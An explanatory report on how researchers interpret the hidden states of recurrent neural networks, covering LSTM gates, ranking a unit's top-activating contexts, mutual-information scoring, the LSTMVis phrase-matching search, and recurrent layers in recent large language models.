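# Finding what recurrent network hidden states represent by searching for matching examples

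## Recurrent networks, hidden states and two ways to study them

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time, such as the words of a sentence or the characters of a computer program. After each item it updates a set of numbers, called its hidden state, and carries them forward to the next item. The hidden state summarises the items processed so far. It is hard to interpret because the network learns how to use these numbers during training, and nobody decides in advance what any of them should represent. Researchers study hidden states in two ways. Some start from activity in the state and search a body of text for the inputs that produce it. Others start from a concept, such as grammatical number, and test whether the state represents it.

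### From one step to the next

Let $x_t$ be the vector that encodes the item at step $t$, and $h_t$ the hidden state after that item. A recurrent network computes

$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

where RNN is a single function with a single set of weights, which the network applies again at every step. In the plainest version the function multiplies $x_t$ and $h_{t-1}$ by a matrix of weights, adds the results, and squashes each sum into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function. Since $h_{t-1}$ depends in turn on $x_{t-1}$ and $h_{t-2}$, the state at any step depends on the whole sequence up to that point. No other channel connects the past to the future. If two different openings leave the network in exactly the same state, it will treat every continuation of them identically, so whatever it has retained about the opening must be somewhere in the state.

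Much of the research on hidden states uses language models, which predict the next word. The network computes its prediction directly from the state as $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$, where $W$ has one row of weights for each word in the vocabulary. Each row yields a score, a weighted sum of all the numbers in $h_t$, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next. The items can also be single characters. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace*, which has about 3.3 million characters. Larger networks stack several recurrent layers, each with its own state. Every layer above the first takes the state of the layer below as its input, and the top layer makes the prediction.

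A unit is one component of a state vector, and its activation is the value it takes at one step. In *LSTMVis*, Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) used their visualisation tool to examine a language model with two layers of 650 units. A million words of text would produce 1.3 billion hidden-state activations in that model. Searching the activations is practical because there are too many to inspect by eye.

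### Gates, and a second memory

Plain recurrent networks are difficult to train on long sequences. The training signal has to travel backwards through every step, and on the way it tends to shrink to nothing or to blow up. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, addresses the shrinking by keeping a second vector beside the hidden state. This is the cell state, $c_t$. The update has two lines:

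$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$$
$$h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication unit by unit. The vectors $f$, $i$ and $o$ are gates, with one entry between 0 and 1 for each unit. The vector $g$ holds proposed new content, with values between −1 and 1. The network computes all four vectors at each step from the current input and the previous hidden state.

A made-up unit that tracks quotations shows what each gate does. At an opening quotation mark, the input gate $i$ goes to 1 and lets the new content, $g = 1$, into the cell, so $c = 1$. Through the quoted words, $i$ is 0 and the forget gate $f$ is 1, so the cell keeps its value. At the closing mark, $f$ drops to 0 and the cell is cleared. The output gate $o$ controls how much of the cell's value appears in the hidden state, without directly changing the cell. When the cell holds 1, the hidden state is $\tanh(1)$,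 about 0.76, if $o = 1$, and zero if $o = 0$.

To hold a value for long, a cell needs a forget gate very close to 1. Karpathy and colleagues found a unit that stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. If nothing new enters the cell, a forget gate of 0.99 at every step would leave a tenth of the original value after 230 steps, while 0.999 would leave about four fifths. Their LSTMs contained several units whose forget gates stayed above 0.9 almost all the time.

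The output gate makes the network harder to interpret because the cell state can hold information that the hidden state does not currently show. Karpathy and colleagues found no unit whose output gate was consistently open or shut, so a search over hidden states may miss a unit's content at some steps and find it at others. Strobelt and colleagues could analyse either vector with their tool and found cell states easier to work with. They use "hidden states" for both vectors and for single units. This report keeps the terms separate because analysing the two vectors can give different results.

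The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a simpler design with no separate cell state. One gate blends the old hidden state with a newly computed candidate, and another controls how much of the old state goes into that candidate.

### Why a unit has no label

Training rewards a network only for good predictions, so it does not favour a state in which unit 12 means "plural" over one in which unit 400 does. If you shuffle the units of a layer and rearrange the weights to match, the network makes exactly the same predictions. Researchers therefore can't infer what a unit represents from its position in the vector or from the units next to it. The only evidence is what goes into the unit, what it does over time and what it affects downstream.

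A network can represent a concept with a single unit, which is called a local code, or across many units that each also help represent other things, which is called a distributed code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, traces the idea of distributed codes to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986.

An example with two units shows the difficulty. Let $q$ be 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside, and let $p$ do the same for parentheses. Suppose unit A holds $(q+p)/2$ and unit B holds $(q-p)/2$. Unit A has the same value when the text is only in a quotation as when it is only in a parenthesis, and unit B has the same value when the text is in both as when it is in neither. Neither unit alone is always enough to tell whether the text is inside a quotation, but their sum is exactly $q$. The prediction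 step computes weighted sums over all units anyway, so it can use A + B as easily as a dedicated quotation unit.

Real networks seem to contain both kinds of code. Besides the quotation unit, Karpathy and colleagues found units that switched on inside comments in program code, and one that tracked line length, starting high and falling with each character until the next line break. Such units may be exceptions, since Strobelt and colleagues could rarely interpret a single unit in text or biological sequences, apart from some for quotes, brackets and commas. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, however, they found single units that switched on at the start of a standard progression and off when it resolved. One plausible reason for the pattern is that LSTM gates act on each unit separately, which suits a feature with a clear beginning and end, but neither group tested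 this.

### One question from two directions

Asking whether a network "knows" that it is inside a quotation means asking whether its hidden state differs in some consistent way between quoted and unquoted text.

A bottom-up search starts with the hidden state and ends with a concept. A researcher picks a stretch of text and notes which units are strongly active there. They then search a large dataset for other stretches where the same units are active, and look for what those stretches have in common. If nearly all of them are quoted speech, the researcher proposes a reading, meaning a claim about what the unit or group of units represents, such as "these units mark quotations". Karpathy and colleagues did an early, manual version of this by colouring each character of a text according to one cell's activation and inspecting the result. LSTMVis automates the search and handles a whole group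 of units at once.

In top-down probing, the researcher first chooses a concept, such as quotation, and labels every character in a text as inside or outside a quotation, which a short script can do by tracking the quotation marks. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe or diagnostic classifier, to predict the label from the state alone. If the probe does well on text it has not seen, the state contains information about quotation in a form that the probe can extract. Barez and colleagues date the peak of this approach to 2016 to 2019, when researchers used it to recover many linguistic properties from the activations of various networks.

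Each method can miss things that the other finds. A probe tests only for a property that a researcher has already chosen, and a researcher interested in quotations would have had no reason to build one for line length. Colouring the text revealed the line-length counter without anyone specifying it first. But a search that took units A and B from the example above one at a time would return a confusing mixture of quotations and parentheses, whereas a probe would learn to add the two units together. A probe also gives a score over the whole dataset, while a search gives a list of examples that a person still has to interpret. Neither method shows whether the network uses the information when it predicts the closing quotation mark.

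The person running a bottom-up search usually has a hunch, and Strobelt and colleagues call the phrase that a user selects a "hypothesis". The search is still bottom-up because it selects matches based on their activations, without using labels for the concept. A researcher may use labels afterwards to check an interpretation.

The same authors describe LSTMVis as a bottom-up tool, in the sense used here, but they use "top-down" differently. They mean a rule of thumb from visualisation research, associated with Ben Shneiderman, which is to show an overview of everything first and then let the user zoom in and filter. They tried this with projections of all the hidden states and with summary statistics, and found that on large datasets it revealed little that anyone could interpret. Similar overviews go back at least to Jeffrey Elman, who in 1991 used principal component analysis, which reduces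 many dimensions to a few, to follow a recurrent network's hidden state as the network processed a sentence word by word. These overviews use no classifier and no concept chosen beforehand, so they are not top-down in the sense used here. From here on, "top-down" refers only to probing.

### Recurrent layers in current language models

Recurrent layers are still used, although the transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced recurrence with attention. An attention layer stores an entry for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word) and reads those entries directly. This works very well, but the store grows with the length of the text, and the total computation grows with the square of the length. Several developers have brought back recurrent layers to save memory and computation.

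Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models are an example. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes them as interleaving ordinary attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. Each Gated DeltaNet layer carries a matrix of numbers from token to token, and every token revises the matrix without making it larger. The matrix is a hidden state in the sense defined above. (Papers on transformers often use "hidden state" differently, for the vector that passes from one layer to the next at a single token.) Each Gated DeltaNet layer also keeps a short window of recent inputs, which influences what it writes into the matrix and what it reads out.

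The Qwen Team's report, *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), gives higher benchmark scores as a second motive, in addition to efficiency. The team trained three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model. The version with Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for full attention in every layer and 51.2% for a mix of full and short-window attention. The team cautions that the comparison does not isolate which component caused each gain. It kept one attention layer in four because a fixed-size memory has trouble reproducing earlier tokens exactly.

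By late 2026 the design had spread to some of the largest models with public weights. The figures below come from Qwen's model card for its largest open model and from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a running catalogue of model designs. Kimi Delta Attention is closely related to Gated DeltaNet, and Mamba-2 is another type of recurrent layer.

| Model | Release (2026) | Recurrent layers | Attention layers |
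|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | June | 48 (Mamba-2) | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | August | 69 (Gated DeltaNet) | 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | August | 34 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 11 |
| Ling 3.0, 560B version | October | 63 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |

Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, announced in November without public weights, also includes Gated DeltaNet layers, according to a trade-press report, Hardwareluxx's *Qwen4-Max*. DeepSeek V4, Tencent's Hy4 and GLM-5.4 have no such layers. GLM-5.4 runs its middle layers twice for each token, but this is not a recurrence over the text.

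These states are much bigger than an LSTM's. Each recurrent layer of the large Qwen3.8 model has 128 value heads (parallel compartments of a layer), each with a 128-by-128 matrix, so one layer holds about 2.1 million numbers. The model's 69 recurrent layers together hold about 145 million, compared with 1,300 in the hidden state of the LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. Distributed coding is also probably the norm, since a long text updates the same matrix many times, and Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, expects the features carried by those updates to overlap.

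Some evidence suggests that the recurrent state does more than store a compressed copy of the text. In experiments on mixed models, *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that it carries the target of an upcoming lookup. The recurrent layers help build the query, and an attention layer then retrieves the answer. A bottom-up search could usefully look for such targets. Unlike an LSTM, which has to pass everything it retains through the recurrent state, a mixed model can also reach earlier text through its attention layers, so a concept missing from the recurrent state may still be available to the model.

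## Ranking the inputs that activate one unit most

The simplest bottom-up search lists, for each unit, the stretches of text on which that unit is most active. Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2016), in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks*, called these stretches the unit's top-K contexts. They adapted the idea from image-network researchers, who were already collecting the pictures that activate a unit most.

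To build the list, run a corpus through a trained network one token at a time and store the hidden state after each token. With $d$ units and $n$ tokens, the stored states form a matrix

$$M \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times n}$$

in which $M_{it}$ is the activation of unit $i$ at step $t$. Sort row $i$, keep the $K$ steps with the largest values, and print the few words that end at each of those steps. Then read the list and look for something that the entries share. Kádár and colleagues worked with lists of 20, and other researchers have made do with five. A network with several layers has one matrix per layer. If the whole matrix is too big to store, a program can keep just the best $K$ steps so far for each unit. For 650 units and $K = 20$ that means 13,000 entries, however long the corpus is.

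The method assumes that high activations mark the inputs that are important for a unit, as Kádár and colleagues state. This assumption sometimes fails. Even when it holds, the list also depends on several choices made by the person running the search.

### Choices that change the list

Inputs to an LSTM can be ranked by a unit's cell state or by its hidden state, and the two rankings can differ. The made-up quotation unit has a cell state of 1 from the opening mark to the closing mark, so every character inside every quotation ties for first place when ranked by cell state. Ranking by hidden state favors the characters where the output gate is open. If the gate opens mostly at the ends of sentences, the list will consist of sentence endings, and a reader may not notice that all of them lie inside quotations.

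Activations can also be negative, and the sign is arbitrary. If you flip a unit's sign and adjust the weights around it to match, the network makes the same predictions, so a concept can be at the bottom of the range as easily as at the top. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, dealt with this by ranking absolute values. They studied a character-level LSTM with 256 units, trained on about seven million characters of English Wikipedia, and recorded five contexts per unit. Ranking absolute values finds examples from both ends of the range but mixes them together. In the earlier example with quotations and parentheses, unit B held $(q-p)/2$, which is 0.5 in text that is only in a quotation and −0.5 in text that is only in a parenthesis. Absolute values would put both kinds of text in one confusing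 list, whereas a separate list for each end would contain only one kind.

Choosing how much text to print is harder. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez printed the character at the peak and up to 13 characters before it. One unit's contexts ended in "inform", "concentra", "recrea", "accommoda" and "introdu", and they interpreted the unit as marking places where the suffix *-ion* or a variant is likely to come next. The suffix comes after the peak, so it helps to print a little of the following text too, even though the state cannot depend on it. A short window does not help when the cause lies far back; for example, fourteen characters from the middle of a long quotation look like ordinary prose.

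Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, expected the same problem with windows of 32 tokens. They studied transformers using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a state as a sum of a few learned patterns, called atoms, from a large dictionary. An atom has an activation at every token, so researchers can rank its contexts as they would a unit's. Most recent evidence about ranked lists comes from atoms or from vision networks. It probably applies to recurrent units too, since the procedure is the same, but the exact numbers may differ.

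A unit that stays on for many steps can fill its list of top inputs with neighbouring characters from one passage. Keeping only one step per passage removes most of these duplicates. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts that one unit of a vision network responds to, has a similar problem because several regions of the same image can appear in a list. Corpora also contain repeated phrases, so one list that Kádár and colleagues print includes "vegetables on a" twice. The pipeline in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) removes duplicates across its datasets before it selects up to five top samples.

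The corpus limits what a list can contain. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model in pieces of 256 tokens, 15% of the atoms in their largest dictionary never activated. With a corpus closer to the training data, the figure was 1%. The random choice of examples from a corpus also matters. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) had language models write readings of atoms from example texts and scored how well the readings predicted activations. On three of their four measures, the ten best-scoring atoms from different random draws of the same corpus overlapped no more than chance would predict. Claims about which of a network's units are most interpretable should therefore be based on at least two samples.

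Looking only at the top of the ranking also produces measurably less complete descriptions of an atom's activity. Paulo and colleagues gave a language model 40 examples of each atom's activity and asked it to describe what activated the atom. Another model then used the description to judge whether marked tokens in other texts had activated the atom, a test on which guessing scores about 0.5. Descriptions based only on the top examples were often concise and specific, but they did not fit the rest of the atom's activity. Descriptions based on a random sample of activating examples covered more of it, though they sometimes fit the top examples less well. Sampling from each tenth of the ranking could lead to descriptions too broad to be useful.

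The top examples for one of their atoms missed part of what it responds to. They were all about buffers, in the sense of something that separates or protects, but the atom also responded less strongly to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". Covering these words in the reading raised the score from 0.80 to 0.95. But a random sample can also miss a pattern. For another atom, the top examples gave a clear reading about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while the random sample gave a vague one about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57. It seems best to look at both kinds of sample.

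### Cells that follow quotations, lines and indentation

The best-known units in recurrent networks came from a looser procedure that did not rank inputs. Karpathy and colleagues trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs with one to three layers on *War and Peace* and on the source code of the Linux kernel, which had about 6.2 million characters with the files in random order. They took their examples from the best LSTMs and coloured the text by the value of $\tanh(c)$ for one cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1.

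In the kernel code, some cells switched on inside strings or comments, and another switched on inside the parentheses after an `if`. One cell's activation increased with indentation depth. Tracking these features is useful for predicting code, where the next character often depends on how many blocks are still open.

Someone using ranking would probably have misinterpreted the line-length cell. Its activation is highest when a line begins, so its top contexts would all be beginnings of lines, and the obvious interpretation would be "start of a line". The counting is visible only in the lower activations, which a top-K list omits. Coloured text keeps those values but covers much less of the corpus.

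The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, but Karpathy and colleagues unrolled the network for only 100 steps in training. The error signal could therefore travel back at most 100 characters, so training could not directly reward the network for linking an opening mark to a closing mark further away than that. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell first developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. This is plausible, because a forget gate that stays near 1 preserves the cell's value at character 150 in the same way as at character 50, but they did not test it.

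They also measured the fraction of time each gate spent left-saturated (below 0.1) and right-saturated (above 0.9) over the test text. Some forget gates were almost always above 0.9, but none were almost always below 0.1. A cell whose forget gate stayed below 0.1 would discard its memory at every step and respond only to the current input.

In the higher layers, gates were often close to fully open or fully shut. In every model, first-layer gates mostly stayed in between, and the authors could not explain why. In the GRU's first layer, the gates that mix old and new content rarely let the old state through unchanged, which suggests that the layer makes little use of its past. If so, the top contexts for each unit in that layer should mostly share their last character, and a researcher looking for long-range concepts should start in a higher layer.

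Some of the network's predictions are consistent with what the cells appear to track. *War and Peace* has a line break roughly every 70 characters. The LSTM predicted these breaks much better than a model based on counts of 20-character sequences, which are too short to reach back to the previous break. It had a similar advantage on closing brackets. So the network somehow keeps track of position in the line, but the comparison does not show that it uses the particular cell in the picture to do so.

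The paper presents a handful of selected cells but does not report how many the authors inspected or how many made sense, so readers can't tell how common such cells are. It does prove that they exist in networks trained on real text, which nobody had shown before as far as the authors knew. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found patterns that looked meaningful to the eye in about 40 of their 256 units, or roughly one in six, but this figure is rough because they judged each unit from five examples.

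### Units in a network trained on captions

To learn how a network's task shapes its units, Kádár and colleagues studied Imaginet, a model with two GRU pathways that read the same image captions and share word vectors. After the last word, the visual pathway predicts a vector that summarises the picture. The textual pathway predicts the next word at every step. Since both receive the same input, differences between their units should mostly come from what each has to predict.

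The table gives some of their example units, with contexts of three words.

| Pathway | Some of the top contexts | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | "cables on it", "camera parts and", "cords and cables" | home electronics |
| Visual | "with broccoli carrots", "bowl with meat" | food |
| Visual | "two teddy bears", "teddy bears posing" | teddy bears |
| Textual | "other cars driving", "watches cars racing" | a vehicle, then a verb of transport |
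| Textual | "on the shore", "on the floor", "at the end" | a preposition, "the", then a place |

In these examples, the visual units correspond to topics, while the textual units correspond to patterns of words. Looking at five-word contexts revealed more patterns in the textual pathway, such as a unit that responds to captions in which a dog or cat sticks out its head.

Some units depended on earlier words as well as the current one. The top 20 contexts for one textual unit, including "at a baseball", "around a dirt" and "on a grass", all belonged to phrases made of a preposition, an article and something outdoors, but the unit was not active at the preposition itself. To respond at "grass", the network must retain information about the preposition two words earlier. The authors picked out this unit with a classifier that also had the recent words as input, to control for what those words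 alone could predict.

They then plotted the activations of selected visual units through whole captions. Some units switched on at a topical word and stayed on until the end, but a food unit was more complicated. In one caption it was modestly active at "broccoli", dropped during "on a", rose again at "plate" and "with", and peaked at "potatoes". Its top 20 contexts all contained several foods, so it seems to respond most to a food that accompanies another. The plots are persuasive, but they cover only captions on which the unit's activation was in its highest tenth, so they share the lists' main weakness.

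### Scoring a unit over every step

The impression that visual units follow topics and textual units follow grammar rests on a few examples that someone chose. To test it over all units, Kádár and colleagues used mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For each unit they sorted the activations from all steps into 20 bins, each holding 5% of them. They then compared the bin $a$ with the context $c$:

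$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} p(a,c)\,\log\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(a,c)$ is the fraction of steps at which bin and context occur together, and $p(a)$ and $p(c)$ are their separate frequencies. The context was the last one to three words or the last one to three dependency labels, which give each word's grammatical role, such as subject or determiner. The score is zero if the bin is independent of the context and reaches its maximum of $\log 20$, or about 3.0 with natural logarithms, if the context determines the bin.

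Mutual information can distinguish two units whose top-20 lists look equally convincing. Suppose a context occurs 13,000 times in a corpus of 260,000 words, or 5% of the time. Unit X is in its top bin at exactly those 13,000 steps. Unit Y has the same context at its 20 most active steps, but the other 12,980 occurrences are scattered over its bins at random. The mutual information between the unit's bin and the presence of the context is about 0.20 for X and practically zero for Y.

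For each type of context, the authors took the median score over all the units in each pathway and computed $\log(\mathrm{MI}_{\text{textual}}/\mathrm{MI}_{\text{visual}})$. They resampled the data 5,000 times to see how much this log ratio varied. The log ratio was clearly higher for dependency labels than for words at all three context lengths, and the resampled ranges did not overlap. This suggests that units in the textual pathway are more closely tied to grammar than those in the visual pathway. The result covers every unit and every step, and it supports the impression from the examples.

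In the journal version of the paper, *Representation of Linguistic Form and Function in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Kádár, Chrupała and Alishahi (2017) add a separate language model, which scored much like the textual pathway. They also caution that scores can be compared between networks but not easily between types of context. For example, if every three-word sequence in a corpus occurred only once, the sequence would determine the bin perfectly, and every unit would get the maximum score, even one with random activations.

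In this version the authors also use mutual information to find the unit in each network that scores highest for sequences of three dependency labels, and then print its top five contexts. This makes the choice of unit less arbitrary, but it also introduces a concept, grammatical role, before the search begins, which is a step towards probing. A person still has to interpret the contexts. The authors propose that all three units respond to an animate subject or main noun followed by a participle or a prepositional phrase, and they admit that the visual unit fits less well. But the language model's unit does not fit well either. Its contexts are "cookie attached to", "people sitting in", "purses sitting on", "and talks on" and "desserts sitting next", and only one of them names anything animate. "Something attached or sitting somewhere" would describe four of the five better.

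A measure over all steps can also help choose between two readings of the same list. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found a unit that peaked at the ends of words such as "predictions" and "relativism", and also after "according" inside "accordingly". The unit might mark the end of a familiar string or signal that a space is coming. Over the whole training text, its activation had a correlation of only 0.08 with the network's predicted probability of a space, which counts against the second reading.

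### Below the top of the list, and across units

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that looking at a unit's top examples encourages people to assume they represent its general behaviour. In vision networks, they often don't. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) automatically generated unit descriptions that fitted the top 0.1% of images well, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different things, except for simple concepts such as colours. This may be partly because the test set had few pictures of each complex concept, so the ranking soon ran out of them. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024), a network had learned a known bias that showed in examples from the middle of the activation range but not in the top ones.

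Sampling mid-range activations is not enough when a concept is spread over several units. In the earlier example, unit A, $(q+p)/2$, reaches 1 only where the text is inside both a quotation and a parenthesis, so its top contexts would suggest that it detects this rare combination. Text inside only one of the two would give 0.5 in either case, so distinguishing quotations from parentheses also requires unit B.

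Real networks fall between this case and the quotation cell. *Tabula nearly rasa* (2019) reports on character-level LSTMs in three languages, each with one unit that tracks word boundaries. A classifier given only this unit found a large share of the boundaries, but one given the whole hidden state usually did better. In German, on a stricter test with new words, the single unit did better. Ranking the contexts that activate this unit most would correctly identify what it tracks but miss some of what the network represents about word boundaries.

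Karpathy and colleagues found a single cell that tracks line length, but a network can also spread this information across many features. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a transformer, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in its activations, and each feature in a family covers part of the curve. The contexts that activate any one feature most would all be at about the same distance into a line. A researcher would have to look at many of the features together to see that the model is counting characters.

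## Selecting a phrase and finding others with the same active units

A list of top contexts starts from a single unit, so it works poorly when several units represent something together. LSTMVis starts from a phrase instead, so the user doesn't need to know in advance which units matter or how many. *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure, and Strobelt and colleagues published a journal version in 2018.

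### From a phrase to a set of units

According to the instructions Strobelt and colleagues released with their code, the user provides three files: the state vector at every step, a number that identifies the word at every step, and a dictionary that turns those numbers back into words. The user also specifies which layer to search. The tool never runs the network itself, so it works with any model that produces a vector at each step.

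The screen shows the text with one line above it for each unit, rising and falling with the unit's activation. The user drags across a few words to choose the seed phrase and sets a threshold, $\ell$. A unit counts as "on" if its activation is at least $\ell$ at every step of the phrase. The units that pass this test form the set

$$S_1 = \{\, i : h_{t,i} \ge \ell \ \text{ for every step } t \text{ in the seed phrase} \,\}$$

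where $h_{t,i}$ is the activation of unit $i$ at step $t$. (If the user has loaded cell states, $c_{t,i}$ takes its place.) A unit's lowest activation in the phrase therefore decides whether it belongs. Here is an invented example with six units.

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest activation in the phrase | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| On at ℓ = 0.3 | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
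| On at ℓ = 0.6 | yes | no | no | no | no | no |

At $\ell = 0.3$ the set is $S_1 = \{1, 3, 4\}$, and at $\ell = 0.6$ it shrinks to $\{1\}$. Even if unit 6 reaches 0.9 on one word of the phrase, it drops to 0.2 on another, so it is in neither set.

Some units are on almost all the time and would be in $S_1$ whatever phrase the user chose. To remove them, the user can require units to be off just before the phrase, just after it, or both. Suppose that at the word before the phrase, unit 1 is at 0.6, unit 3 at 0.1 and unit 4 at 0.2. With $\ell = 0.3$ and the "off before" condition, unit 1 is removed and $S_1$ becomes $\{3, 4\}$, the units that switched on when the phrase began. Requiring units to be off afterwards as well keeps only those that switch on when the phrase begins and off when it ends. The user can also remove units one by one.

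The threshold makes the search easy to control. In an earlier prototype, users selected a range of values at each step. Strobelt and colleagues switched to a threshold because selecting ranges was cumbersome for longer phrases and drew attention away from the text. But a single threshold also discards information. Activations of 0.31 and 0.95 count the same, while 0.29 counts as off. A positive threshold also treats strongly negative activations, such as −0.9, as off, although they may be how a unit represents the concept.

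In the earlier two-unit example, unit A held $(q+p)/2$ and unit B held $(q-p)/2$, where $q$ marks quotations and $p$ marks parentheses. In text that is only in a quotation, both units are at 0.5, so a quoted seed phrase with $\ell = 0.3$ gives $S_1 = \{A, B\}$. In text that is only in a parenthesis, B falls to −0.5 and only A is on. Searching for both units can therefore separate quotations from parentheses, which a top-K list for unit A could not. The search still misses text that is in both a quotation and a parenthesis. There, A is at 1 and B is at 0, so only A is on, as in an unquoted parenthesis.

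### Ranking the candidates

A candidate is any stretch of the dataset, from some step $a$ to some step $b$. The program applies the same test to it as to the seed phrase:

$$S_2 = \{\, i : h_{t,i} \ge \ell \ \text{ for all } a \le t \le b \,\}$$

It then ranks candidates by $|S_1 \cap S_2|$, the number of units that the two sets share. If candidates tie, it ranks the one with the smaller $|S_1 \cup S_2|$, the number of units in either set, higher. This favours the candidate whose $S_2$ has fewer units outside $S_1$. Length, $b - a$, breaks any remaining ties; as the paper writes the formula, longer candidates come first. If the user has required units to be off before or after the seed phrase, the same condition applies to $S_2$.

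With $S_1 = \{1, 3, 4\}$, three candidates rank as follows.

| Units on in the candidate | Shared with $S_1$ | Extra units | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 3, 4} | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| {1, 3, 4, 6} | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| {1, 3} | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first two candidates share all three units with the seed phrase, but the second ranks lower because unit 6 is also active. The last candidate has no extra units, but it ranks below both because it lacks unit 4. Extra units matter only when candidates tie on the number of shared units.

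A stretch where all six units are on also shares three units with the seed phrase, so it would rank above {1, 3} despite having three extra units. The Jaccard index, a common alternative, divides the size of the intersection by the size of the union. It would reverse the order, scoring {1, 3} at 2/3 and the six-unit stretch at 3/6. The LSTMVis rule suits a concept that occurs alongside many others, because the units for those other concepts barely affect the ranking. But stretches where a great many units are on will match almost any seed phrase. Some overlap also arises by chance, which is one reason to compare matches with a baseline.

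Length also affects the ranking. Adding a word to a candidate can remove units from $S_2$ but never add any, because a unit must stay above the threshold at every step. A single word can match a ten-word seed phrase if the right units are on at that one step. The program therefore shows a histogram of match lengths, and clicking on a bar keeps only matches of that length. When one candidate contains another and both share the same units with $S_1$, the longer one often ranks higher because some of the units outside $S_1$ have dropped out.

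A text of a million words contains about 500 billion stretches, counting every possible start and end, and scoring them all would take too long. The program considers only those where at least a minimum number of the units in $S_1$ are on. It finds them quickly with run-length encoding, which stores when each unit turns on and off instead of its value at every step. Discarding the other candidates shouldn't change the results as long as enough remain, since the discarded ones share fewer units and would have ranked lower.

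The user sees the top 50 matches with their surrounding text. The background colour of each word shows how many of the units in $S_1$ are on at that step, so the user can see where the pattern begins and fades. If the dataset has annotations, such as parts of speech or the names of people and places, the program can display these as a second set of colours. If 45 of the 50 matches have the same label, that is evidence of what the units represent, but its strength depends on how common the label is in the whole dataset.

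### Parentheses, phrases and chords

Strobelt and colleagues first tested the method on an invented language of parentheses and digits, where they knew what the network had to represent. Parentheses nest at most four levels deep, and each digit gives the current level, so only a 3 can occur inside three open parentheses. They trained an LSTM with two layers of 300 units to predict the next symbol and looked at its cell states. Most of the changes in activation came at parentheses. They then selected "( 4", the start of a stretch at the fourth level, and found several units that stayed on there. The same units were on at other fourth-level stretches nearby, including an empty pair of parentheses and a longer run of 4s.

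The empty pair is informative because it contains no digit. An opening parenthesis looks the same at every level, so a unit that is on only after the fourth one must depend on something earlier. That could be the number of open parentheses or the last digit, since a parenthesis that opens right after a 3 always leads to level four. Four opening parentheses in a row would distinguish the two explanations. The paper presents the example as a proof of concept, since earlier research had already shown that recurrent networks can learn simple counting languages.

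Their main example with natural language used the model with two layers of 650 units, trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text with grammatical annotations. They selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement" and kept the units that turned off when the network read "improvement". All the matches they show are noun phrases, of various lengths and starting with different words. When they selected "has invited" and did not require the units to turn off afterwards, the matches were the beginnings of verb phrases. They report that other noun phrases and verb phrases gave similar results.

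These matches suggest that the model distinguishes the two types of phrase, although nobody trained it to. But the first set of units turns off when the noun arrives, so these units may instead mark that a noun is still to come. That would be directly useful for predicting the next word, and it would produce the same matches. Comparing noun phrases that end with the noun to ones that continue after it, or checking whether the units are on elsewhere when the model predicts a noun, could help separate these explanations.

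The authors say the tool is meant to provide clues for further analysis and cannot confirm or reject a hypothesis like this. They did some of that analysis outside the tool. For every labelled phrase of two or more words in part of the treebank, they computed $S_1$ as if a user had selected the phrase, which gave an on-off pattern over all the units. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to plot the patterns in two dimensions. Noun phrases and verb phrases mostly fell in different regions.

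This is better evidence than two selected phrases and their matches, because it covers the whole labelled sample. PCA also doesn't use the labels, so the difference between noun phrases and verb phrases must account for much of the variation in the patterns. However, the separation doesn't establish what the units respond to. Noun phrases often contain "the" or "a", and verb phrases often contain "has" or "will", so some of the separation could come from individual words. The follow-up also worked in the opposite direction, starting with labelled phrases and comparing their hidden states, which is closer to probing than to a bottom-up search.

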